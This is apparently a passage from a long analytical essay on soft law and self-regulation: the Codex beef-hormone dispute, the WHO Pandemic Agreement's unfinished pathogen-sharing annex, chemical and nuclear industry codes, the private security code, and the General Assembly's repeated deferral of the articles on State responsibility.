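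The best-known dispute concerned the European Community's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American and Canadian farmers commonly used. In 1991 the Codex Commission declined to adopt standards for these hormones. It voted again in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, and adopted standards for five of them by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban.

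The first panel of judges ruled in 1997 that European rules had to conform to the Codex standards unless Europe could justify the difference. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in January 1998, saying that governments had not agreed to make voluntary standards binding and that a country could choose a higher level of protection without a special burden of proof. Europe still lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. It kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada to do the same for a smaller amount. Europe and the United States settled most of their dispute in 2009, when Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

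So an agreement with an enforcement procedure gave a voluntary standard consequences, although Europe still did not change its rule. These consequences also made standards more contentious. In 2012 the Codex Commission approved limits for ractopamine, another drug that makes farm animals leaner, by only 69 votes to 67. Governments that could once have let a standard pass and ignored it now had a reason to vote against it. Codex standards had lost the advantage that Abbott and Snidal saw in soft law, which is that governments argue less over wording nobody can enforce.

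### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's Assembly can also adopt legally binding treaties, as it did on 20 May 2025 with the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Governments had not agreed on how to share dangerous viruses and the vaccines that companies make from them, so they left those details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing".

The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from WHO because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 the Assembly adopted a framework for pandemic influenza. The framework is not a treaty, but manufacturers that receive virus samples through it sign binding contracts with WHO, promising vaccines, other products or know-how in return. A non-binding text can gain force through contracts as well as legislation.

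The Pandemic Agreement would extend this bargain to other pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests, and would donate at least half of that. The annex has to specify who must sign a contract and when.

Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have to share their data without any guarantee of vaccines, because WHO wouldn't know who had used it. Supporters of open access reply that registration and contracts could slow research when speed matters most. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company can design some vaccines from a sequence alone, so an annex that covered only physical samples would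 leave a large gap.

The negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. That month they agreed to ask for an extension to May 2027 or a special session in 2026, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported some convergence but no consensus. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests. Delegates told the network they saw no reason to rush.

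The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. Governments repeated their commitment to complete it for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Delegates at The Hague in 1930 rejected a similar arrangement for territorial waters. The Assembly's version has kept the text agreed in 2025 intact, but no state can sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

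## Codes that industries wrote for themselves, from the 1980s

Companies have also written safety codes for their own industries, usually after an accident or scandal turned the public against the whole industry. Jennifer Nash found environmental codes only among American trade associations whose industries people considered unsafe or untrustworthy. A company in such an industry has trouble repairing its reputation alone. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey of opinion that the chemical company Dow carried out around its Canadian plants in the early 1980s. People living within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. Dow therefore needed its competitors to behave better too, but each of them had a reason to let the others pay for the improvement.

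### When a company keeps a costly promise

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten paint makers promise to run filters that cost each of them $2 million a year. Each company that keeps the promise improves the industry's reputation, and that improvement is worth $0.5 million a year to each of the ten. If they all comply, each gains $5 million and pays $2 million, so it ends up $3 million better off. A company that secretly switches off its filters saves $2 million and loses only the $0.5 million its own compliance would have brought it, so it ends up $4.5 million better off instead of $3 million. The other nine have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody runs a filter and nobody gains anything. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

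A code can prevent free riding if breaking it costs more than it saves. Let *g* be the company's gain from a breach, *p* the chance that somebody detects the breach, and *L* the company's loss if they do. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

*pL* > *g*

In the example *g* is $1.5 million, the $2 million saved minus the $0.5 million lost.

| Arrangement | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Does the company comply? |
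|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report on themselves, and some customers leave a company that is caught | 5% | $10m | $0.5m | No |
| Auditors visit, but only the other members see the results | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | No |
| Auditors visit and publish, and some customers leave | 40% | $10m | $4m | Yes |
| Companies report on themselves, but a regulator can close the plant | 5% | $40m | $2m | Yes |

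Audits raise *p*. Customers raise *L* by taking their business elsewhere, insurers by charging more, and regulators by imposing penalties. In the second row, the auditors find many breaches, but the company still comes out ahead because the only consequence is some embarrassment.

The condition is a simplification. Some managers keep promises because they think they should, and sometimes the safer process is also cheaper, so a company gains nothing by breaching the code. A very large company may benefit so much from the industry's reputation that it complies even if others don't. Managers may also misjudge the chance of detection, or care less about a loss in ten years than about a saving this year.

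Besides free riding, Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, the worst companies have the most reason to join because membership makes them look like everyone else. In moral hazard, a company relaxes its efforts after joining because outsiders can't see what it does. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical industry's code, suggested that most companies might comply voluntarily only if somebody forced the minority of free riders to comply as well.

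### Responsible Care in Canada

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions, called Responsible Care, in 1979. When it asked its members' chief executives to sign a few years later, several hesitated. Their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement after an accident to decide how careful a company should have been.

In early December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian association then made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Moffet and colleagues date the decision to 1984, but the association's own timeline (CIAC, *Our History*) puts it at a special meeting in January 1985, which seems likelier given the date of the leak. The companies wanted to prevent a similar accident in Canada and hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

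Company experts drafted six codes of practice with 152 requirements, covering a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. A panel of 12 outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed six or seven versions of each code. The association required members to publish their emissions from 1993 and introduced outside verification at about the same time. The verification teams included people from the surrounding community.

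Outsiders gave the code some of its force. At least one company reported that its banks had lowered their lending rates because membership made it a safer borrower. The lawyers' worry was also reasonable, because Canadian courts look at an industry's normal practice when a company claims to have taken proper care. Moffet and colleagues expected judges to hold chemical companies to a standard like Responsible Care, though they knew of few cases. The association itself rarely punished anyone. It asked one member to leave for failing to consult the public, but it did not automatically expel companies that broke the law. In 1995 one member, Tioxide, received what was then the largest penalty imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws.

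Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999. New reporting rules, government programmes and legal limits on some chemicals contributed to the fall, so nobody can say how much of it the code caused.

American companies adopted a version in 1988, and by 2025 associations in 64 countries or regions ran programmes, according to CIAC. These programmes have been very different from one another. In 2004 Moffet and colleagues noted that many national associations did not require members to take part, and that many programmes in developing countries had no audits.

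### Did American members pollute less?

The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices described what a company should organise and let it decide what results to aim for. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the amount and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and the chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Under these rules both *p* and *L* were low.

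King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether an industry code could work without penalties. Many economists expected it to fail. Other scholars thought that shared know-how, new values and embarrassment in front of other chief executives could take the place of penalties.

The two researchers followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US government and giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and type of product, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. Members made up about a tenth of the companies but owned roughly a third of the plants.

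Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members in 1990, as adverse selection would predict. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to be members. In one model, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this model relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it could easily have missed an effect. King and Lenox were confident only that membership had not sped up improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members accounted for the faster progress after 1990. The researchers suggested that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

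Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found a worse result. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase from joining was equivalent to between three and four years of that reduction.

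They tried to deal with the selection problem by predicting membership from factors that should not directly affect emissions at the plant in question. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow keener to join, but it would not directly change emissions at one in Louisiana. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. This is a strong assumption, because the programme was supposed to spread good practice.

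The size of the effect also depends heavily on statistical choices. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee, though some of its calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. It also found that members' air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. The harm therefore appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between the two groups. The adjustments are reasonable, since members started out dirtier and had more to cut, but I would put much more weight on the finding in both versions that membership did not help than on the 15.9 per cent figure.

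The results for accidents were the opposite. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents. The condition above may explain why accidents and emissions differ. An explosion is hard to hide and wrecks the company's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. For explosions, *p* and *L* are therefore high even without a code, and a company that learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so.

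### What outside certification changed

The American association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a new system in 2002. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that Terry Yosie, an industry representative, responded to the pollution findings that October by pointing out that the new system had replaced the old codes. The programme also needed something new to offer, because government rules covered 75 per cent of its original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013).

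From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. The auditors visit the headquarters and some plants to check whether the company has a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, but they do not set a limit on emissions. The company must renew its certificate every three years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used the switch to compulsory certification as a natural experiment. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to test whether the switch changed the gap in emissions between members and non-members, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind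 of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

These are the best studies of the question, but they don't show that certification did nothing. A small effect could be hard to distinguish from normal variation in emissions, and serious accidents are so rare that an effect on them would also be hard to detect. The two studies also share two authors, a control group and a period, so they are not fully independent. Studies of ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management that the American scheme drew on, have been more favourable. The two that Vidovic and colleagues considered the most systematic both found that certified plants had reduced pollution more than uncertified ones.

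The most likely explanation for the disappointing result is that the auditors checked procedures instead of emissions. An audit makes a missing procedure more likely to be found, but a company with every procedure in place can still emit as much as before. The audits that AI developers have promised could have the same problem.

King has been more optimistic. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he writes that successful programmes often use outside checkers, and that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise". The later studies do not support that conclusion for emissions or accidents. The association's own report, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (American Chemistry Council, 2025), gives a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but no figure for non-members, so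 it cannot show whether members did better.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry police itself better. In December the American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

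INPO's inspectors are mostly experienced plant staff, some on loan from other companies. They watch operators at work, interview them and examine records. Around 2011 they visited each of 66 sites every two years, and an inspection took five to six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but at a yearly meeting its president shows them to the chief executives of all the companies, who can see which company is rated lowest.

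The chief executives have good reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. The operators also own a mutual insurer, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He campaigns for nuclear power and has a low opinion of the official regulator, but INPO membership is clearly voluntary only in a formal sense.

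The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine an operator or close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the sociologist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first detailed account of INPO and judged it a surprising success. One of his main cases was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had warned its owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for several years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. After INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, the president resigned and the chairman retired early. INPO's pressure worked only after the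 NRC had acted.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and only one or two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but over the same years the NRC tightened its rules and operators learned from experience. Because all the operators joined INPO almost at once, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. The evidence for INPO's effect is therefore mostly Rees's interviews and a plausible mechanism, which is weaker than the evidence from the chemical studies.

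Critics have mostly objected to the secrecy of INPO's ratings. If the ratings were public, local residents and investors could press a badly run plant to improve, and *L* would go up. INPO replies that plant staff would then hide their mistakes from inspectors, so *p* would go down. This argument has some force, but secrecy means that outsiders have to trust INPO. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion during years of inspections.

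Others doubted that the regulator was much of a threat. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) complained of the NRC's "pro-industry tilt" and found that some high-priority safety issues had been unresolved for nearly 20 years. Two congressmen had already asked GAO (1991), Congress's audit office, to review how the NRC worked with INPO. They thought INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work if the NRC used them properly. The two organizations still work together, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 under an international treaty on nuclear safety.

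### Copies of the nuclear model

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators in many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989. WANO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants and keeps the results confidential. No single regulator backs it, and its members work under governments that vary greatly in strictness. WANO aimed to review each plant at least once every six years until the Fukushima accident in 2011 persuaded its members to accept reviews every four years, with a follow-up visit in between.

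The oil industry considered the model after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, said that any body like INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission's report also called for both such a body and strong federal regulation, in a chapter titled *Safety is not proprietary*.

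Oil & Gas Journal listed several reasons why the model would fit the oil industry less well. The industry has many more companies, their rigs move around, and there may be more than one right way to drill a well. Oil companies also compete directly, so they worry about exposing trade secrets, and agreements among their executives may break competition law. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation. The commission had advised against giving the institute the job.

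### The private security code

In September 2007, guards from the American security company Blackwater shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, while protecting US diplomats. The next year, 17 governments endorsed the Montreux Document, a non-binding summary of what international law already required of states that hire, host or license such companies. The Swiss government then helped the industry write rules for the companies themselves.

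Fifty-eight companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in Geneva in November 2010. It allows guards to use firearms only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a grave crime that threatens life. Companies must also vet and train their guards, keep track of weapons and report incidents. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, when signing still required very little of them.

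That September, companies, governments and campaign groups created the International Code of Conduct Association to supervise the code. Only 135 companies joined as founding members, less than a fifth of the signatories. Members had to pay fees and accept outside scrutiny, and many of the other signatories may have wanted only to sign the code.

The three groups each hold a third of the seats on the association's board, so the companies cannot outvote the other two. To become certified, a company hires an independent auditor to check it against a recognised security standard, and then sends the association further information about its human rights risks. The association's staff also monitor members and visit some of their operations.

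Anyone who claims that a breach has harmed them can complain to the association, which first directs them to the company's own complaints procedure. If that procedure is unfair or doesn't work, the association can recommend changes or offer to mediate. The board can ask a company to correct its conduct and can suspend or expel a company that refuses, but it cannot order compensation.

Expulsion matters because some of the governments that hire or regulate these companies require membership. The US State Department said in 2013 that it expected to require membership from companies bidding for its next large contract to protect diplomats, and it later did so. Since 2015, Switzerland has required companies that provide security services abroad from its territory to join. For companies that depend on this work, *L* may be the loss of a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

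A government can also weaken the threat by rehiring a company after a scandal. The State Department did not renew Blackwater's contract in Baghdad in 2009 after Iraq refused the company a licence. But in 2010 the department gave a place on its next worldwide contract to a joint venture that included a Blackwater affiliate. The threat is even weaker for companies whose customers don't care about the code. The Russian mercenary group Wagner never joined the association, and the governments that hired it in Africa did not ask it to.

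## Legal drafts the General Assembly keeps deferring, 2001 to 2028

The International Law Commission finished its articles on State responsibility in 2001, and the General Assembly has put off deciding their legal form ever since. Although governments have neither adopted nor rejected the articles, international courts and tribunals have cited them hundreds of times, often as a statement of existing law. Judges and arbitrators have thus supported the articles much as customers support the private security code, which companies have most reason to follow when a customer insists on it.

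### What the articles cover

The 59 articles apply once somebody claims that a state has broken a rule of international law. They cover whose conduct counts as the state's own, what can excuse a breach, how the state must make up for it, and how other states may respond. The rules themselves, such as those on how states must treat prisoners, investors or their neighbours, come from treaties and customary law.

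Deciding whose conduct counts as the state's, which lawyers call "attribution", can be difficult. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Cossacks who were helping the police keep order, but were not police officers themselves, attacked members of the punk group Pussy Riot, who took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. In its 2023 judgment the Court referred to two of the articles on state responsibility. Article 5 covers people whom the law authorises to exercise public powers, and article 7 makes the state answer for them even when they exceed those powers. The Court found a direct link between the attack and the public-order duties that the state had invited the Cossacks to perform, and treated this as a strong reason to hold Russia responsible. The case appears in the UN Secretary-General's latest compilation of decisions that cite the articles, *Responsibility of States for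 internationally wrongful acts* (2025).

### The two-stage recommendation of 2001

The Commission had worked on the subject, with long interruptions, since the 1950s. The last special rapporteur, the Australian James Crawford, completed the draft, but the members disagreed about what the Assembly should do with it. Some wanted a convention like the one on the law of treaties. Others feared that delegates at a conference would undo parts of the text, or that few states would ratify the result.

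This disagreement also affected the content. The Commission's 1996 draft included a part on settling disputes through conciliation and arbitration. States can take on such procedures only by agreeing to them in a treaty, so the Commission left that part out in 2001 and suggested that the Assembly could return to the subject if it negotiated a convention.

The members narrowly chose to recommend that the Assembly first take note of the articles and later consider a conference. The Assembly took note of them in resolution 56/83 on 12 December 2001. It also attached the articles to the resolution and commended them to governments' attention, but left open whether it would ever adopt them. Commending the articles went slightly further than taking note of them, but committed no government to follow them.

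### A decision every three years

The Assembly has returned to the articles every three years since 2004, each time commending them again and setting a date for the next discussion. In 2022 it seemed to want to end the deferrals. It told the Sixth Committee to examine the question in 2025 "with a view to taking a decision", and asked the UN Secretariat to report on what the Assembly had done with the Commission's other drafts.

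A working group open to all states met three times in October and November 2025 under Pedro Sloboda of Brazil. On 21 November the Sixth Committee adopted a resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations' session summary, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. The resolution defers the question to the Assembly's 83rd session in 2028, when another working group will hold four meetings on consecutive days, again "with a view to taking a decision". It also encourages governments to continue informal talks until then, and to commemorate the articles' 25th anniversary during the session that began in September 2026.

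Delegations also disagreed about how often to discuss the articles. Several wanted to do so every year or every other year to keep up momentum. Others were content with every three years or wanted a longer gap, which would give courts time to produce more decisions.

The Assembly can decide by majority, but the Sixth Committee normally waits until nobody objects, and delegates stressed in 2025 that they wanted consensus on the future of the articles. This makes postponement the easiest result to reach, because it keeps the subject on the agenda for governments that want a convention and leaves the text as it is for those that don't.

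### How judges use the articles

The United Nations counted 970 references to the articles in 420 publicly available decisions from January 2001 to January 2025. Arbitral tribunals, which in this field mostly hear investors' claims against governments, made 669 of the references. The European Court of Human Rights made 103 and the International Court of Justice 35. References rose from about 16 a year in the first ten years to about 65 a year between 2015 and 2024.

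One arbitration shows how a tribunal can use the Commission's articles, which no state has ratified, to fill a gap in a binding agreement. The Canadian company Eco Oro held rights to mine gold in Santurbán, a high moorland in Colombia that supplies water to nearby cities. When Colombia restricted mining there, the company brought a claim under the trade agreement between Canada and Colombia, and the arbitrators found that Colombia had breached its duty to treat the investment fairly. The agreement had no standard for compensating this kind of breach, so in July 2024 the arbitrators turned to customary international law as reflected in the Commission's articles. They applied article 36, which requires a state to compensate for financial damage caused by its breach, but awarded the company nothing because it had not proved its loss.

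Courts in other fields use the articles in the same way. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by an association of older Swiss women about their government's climate policy. Every country contributes to climate change, so the Court had to decide whether it could judge Switzerland separately. It cited article 47, on breaches by several states, and the commentary, which says each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations.

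These cases help to explain why postponement has done the articles so little harm. The articles on State responsibility could rely on courts and tribunals that already existed, whereas the Draft Code of Offences needed a criminal court to apply it, and for decades there was none. Investment and human rights treaties give these existing bodies their powers and set out the main obligations, but often include little on attribution or interest payments. For those questions, a judge can cite a numbered article with a commentary that has already collected the precedents, which is much easier than searching diplomatic papers and old cases for the customary rule. The next judge can then cite both the article and the earlier decision.

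Judges had begun using the Commission's draft articles before it finished them. In 1997 the International Court of Justice used one to decide whether Hungary could plead necessity, a kind of emergency defence, for abandoning a dam project on the Danube. A UN collection, *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, Second Edition* (2023), includes references to the drafts from as early as 1973.

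The totals overstate the articles' influence in some ways. They include decisions in which a tribunal discussed an article but found that it did not apply. In a 2024 case between the American fund Mason Capital and South Korea, for instance, the arbitrators held that a trade agreement's narrower rules on attribution displaced article 8, which covers people acting under a state's direction. Investors also brought many more claims over this period, so references would probably have risen even if arbitrators' opinion of the articles had not changed.

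References also cluster on a few subjects.

| Subject | Articles | References, 2001 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as the state's | 4–11 | 262 |
| Reparation, including compensation and interest | 31, 34–39 | 311 |
| Countermeasures (breaking an obligation to make another state keep its own) | 49–54 | 15 |
| Serious breaches of the most fundamental rules | 40–41 | 8 |
| Claims by states other than the injured one | 48 | 3 |

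The subjects in the last three rows include most of what governments argued about while the Commission was drafting. Judges have hardly tested these articles, but this may be because few cases require them, not because judges doubt them. An investor who wants compensation, for example, rarely needs a rule on countermeasures between governments. The 970 references are good evidence that the rules on attribution and reparation have gained authority, but very little evidence of whether the most disputed articles have.

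### Authority without ratification

David Caron had expected something like this in a 2002 article, where he argued that the Commission's text might gain more authority than a treaty with the same content. If few states join a treaty, a government can say that the others have rejected its rules. Delegates may also weaken the wording before they adopt it, and states may ratify with reservations. If a text never goes to governments for ratification, nobody can point to states that failed to join, and a tribunal can treat the text as a record of customary law and apply it to any government.

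Caron also feared that arbitrators would defer too readily to the articles, because numbered articles with a commentary look like legislation. Arbitrators work under time pressure, and many are not specialists in general international law. He wanted them to treat the articles more like the work of legal scholars, which a court may find persuasive but should check against what states do.

The record of other conventions supports part of his argument. The 2004 convention on the immunity of states needs 30 parties to enter into force and still lacked them in 2025. The convention on the law of treaties took 11 years to enter into force, but it now has well over 100 parties, and courts routinely apply many of its rules even to states outside it. An unratified text may therefore do better than a convention that few states join, but it is much less clear that it does better than a successful one.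 Nobody can know in advance which kind a conference on State responsibility would produce.

Murphy's objection that jurists come close to legislating applies here too. If the Commission proposes a rule that goes beyond what states accept as law, and judges then cite it as custom, a small group of lawyers has in effect made law for everyone.

Courts can quickly accept a draft article as customary law. Article 16 makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state break international law. In 2007 the International Court of Justice said in Bosnia's case against Serbia that the article reflected a customary rule, but offered almost no evidence of state practice. Judges can also misread the text they defer to. In 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights said that the articles' conditions for responsibility reflected custom, and listed damage among them, alongside attribution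 and breach. The articles require only attribution and breach. The Commission had deliberately left damage out as a general condition because some treaties forbid conduct whether or not it harms anyone.

Governments have had many chances to object, and they rely on the articles when it suits them. But a state's failure to object at a debate held every three years is weak evidence that it accepts all 59 articles. The complaint about lawmaking is weakest against the rules on reparation, because the Commission was mostly writing down old law. An international court had already held in the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928 that a state must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of its wrongful act. The complaint is much stronger against the articles on helping another state and on claims by states that were not injured, which went further beyond what was settled in 2001.

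### For and against a convention

Supporters of a convention, such as Portugal and Mexico, can answer this complaint by pointing out that negotiating one would let every government take part in making the rules. In 2025 supporters also argued that a convention would make the law more certain and could include procedures for settling disputes, which would make it harder for states to abuse the rules. Some warned that if the Sixth Committee kept failing to act, governments would seem uninterested and courts would develop the law in different directions.

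The United States and Britain want to leave the articles as they are. Thornton (2025), giving the American position in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, doubted that many states would accept a convention and said that certain articles go beyond existing customary law. She was more concerned that negotiations could lead to the "redrafting, questioning, or undermining of well-accepted rules". She proposed waiting to see how state practice develops.

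Britain's representative made a similar case on the same day in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025). He said the drafters had struck a careful balance over several decades and that negotiations could upset it. Both governments added, in almost the same words, that the lack of a convention had not stopped people from using the articles widely. Caron had observed the same thing, but the two governments used it as an argument for doing nothing.

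The American position is cautious, but it is also convenient, because while the articles remain a draft, a government can rely on the ones it likes and call the others proposals. Britain used the unratified London Declaration this way in 1914. Waiting for state practice also has a weakness, because much of the practice since 2001 has come from arbitrators. When arbitrators cite one another, the articles gain authority without any action by governments.

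But a failed conference could damage the articles, and the Hague conference of 1930 suggests that it would damage some more than others. Rules that delegates openly accepted at The Hague survived that conference's failure, so the basic rules on attribution and reparation would probably survive too. The articles on countermeasures and on claims by uninjured states would be in more danger, since delegates would have to say openly how far they disagree about them. Supporters of a convention may see that as a reason to hold a conference, because judges should know if governments don't accept a rule.

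Some delegations suggested a compromise in which the Assembly would adopt the articles as a declaration or in a resolution. The Assembly would then be recommending a text it has so far only noted, without requiring states to ratify it. This would weaken the complaint that governments never approved the articles. But the compromise might be hard to arrange, because the United States could hardly support a declaration that all 59 articles are existing law while saying that several are not. Any attempt to mark the exceptions would start the negotiation that the compromise is meant to avoid.

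The Secretariat produced its note on procedural options for the 2025 debate. Britain called the note valuable but did not agree with all of it. Almost every side can find support in the Assembly's past decisions on the Commission's drafts.

| What the Assembly did | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Called a conference | Law of treaties, 1966 | Convention adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980 |
| Negotiated a convention through its own committees | Immunity of states, 1991 | Convention adopted in 2004 but not in force by 2025 |
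| Took note and later stopped fixing dates | Nationality when one state replaces another, 1999 | Since 2011, the Assembly returns to it only if a state asks |
| Took note and kept fixing dates | Responsibility of international organizations, 2011 | Repeated debates without a decision on a convention |

The Commission asked the Assembly to adopt the draft on nationality as a declaration, but the Assembly took note of it instead, which is a bad sign for the compromise.

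### How crimes against humanity left the cycle

In 2019 the Commission finished draft articles on crimes against humanity, which are acts such as murder, torture and enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and recommended a convention based on them. The Assembly took note of the articles that year but postponed a decision on the convention, and did the same in 2020 and 2021. The draft seemed likely to be deferred repeatedly, like the articles on State responsibility.

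In 2022, however, Mexico, Gambia and other supporters obtained a resolution that set aside extra sessions in April 2023 and April 2024 to discuss the text itself. On 4 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/122, which committed governments to a timetable, as the United Nations sets out:

- a preparatory session from 19 to 30 January 2026;
- proposals for amendments by 30 April 2026;
- another preparatory session, since fixed for 12 to 15 April 2027;
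- a conference lasting three weeks in 2028 and three more in 2029, to conclude a binding treaty.

The Assembly also adopted this resolution by consensus, but only after hard bargaining. According to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026), Russia led the opposition and finally dissociated itself from the text instead of blocking it. The account comes from two supporters of the treaty, one of whom founded a project that drafted a model convention in 2008. They quote a diplomat as saying that the "possibility to vote has been a crucial element in enabling progress".

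The supporters' readiness to use their large majority is probably the best explanation for the breakthrough. A small group of opponents has great power as long as everybody else insists on consensus, but once they risk losing a vote, they have a reason to bargain. Here they obtained a slow timetable and, at the last minute, a working group in which governments could discuss the draft once more. The extra sessions also mattered, because after two rounds of debate on the articles, opponents found it harder to argue that governments needed more time before starting. When the Sixth Committee discussed the subject in October 2025, 127 states spoke and only 10 opposed the treaty.

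Some governments that resist a convention on State responsibility support one on crimes against humanity. Germany, for example, has backed the treaty on crimes against humanity but has long been wary of reopening the articles on State responsibility. A majority alone does not explain this difference, which depends on whether a draft needs a treaty to take effect. Judges can use a rule on compensation by citing it. Much of the draft on crimes against humanity would have no effect without a treaty, because it consists largely of duties on governments to pass criminal laws, extradite suspects or share evidence, and judges can't create those duties.

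Opponents were still able to slow the process down at the January 2026 session. Russia challenged the election of the chairman, Declan Smyth of Ireland, within five minutes of the opening. Russia, China, Egypt and a few others then reopened the question of how many officers the committee should have. The officers matter because they will run the 2027 session, which is to recommend rules for the conference, including what happens if consensus fails. The dispute ended in a secret ballot for the two Eastern European posts. Ukraine received 126 votes, Slovenia 112 and Russia 74, short of the 83 it needed.

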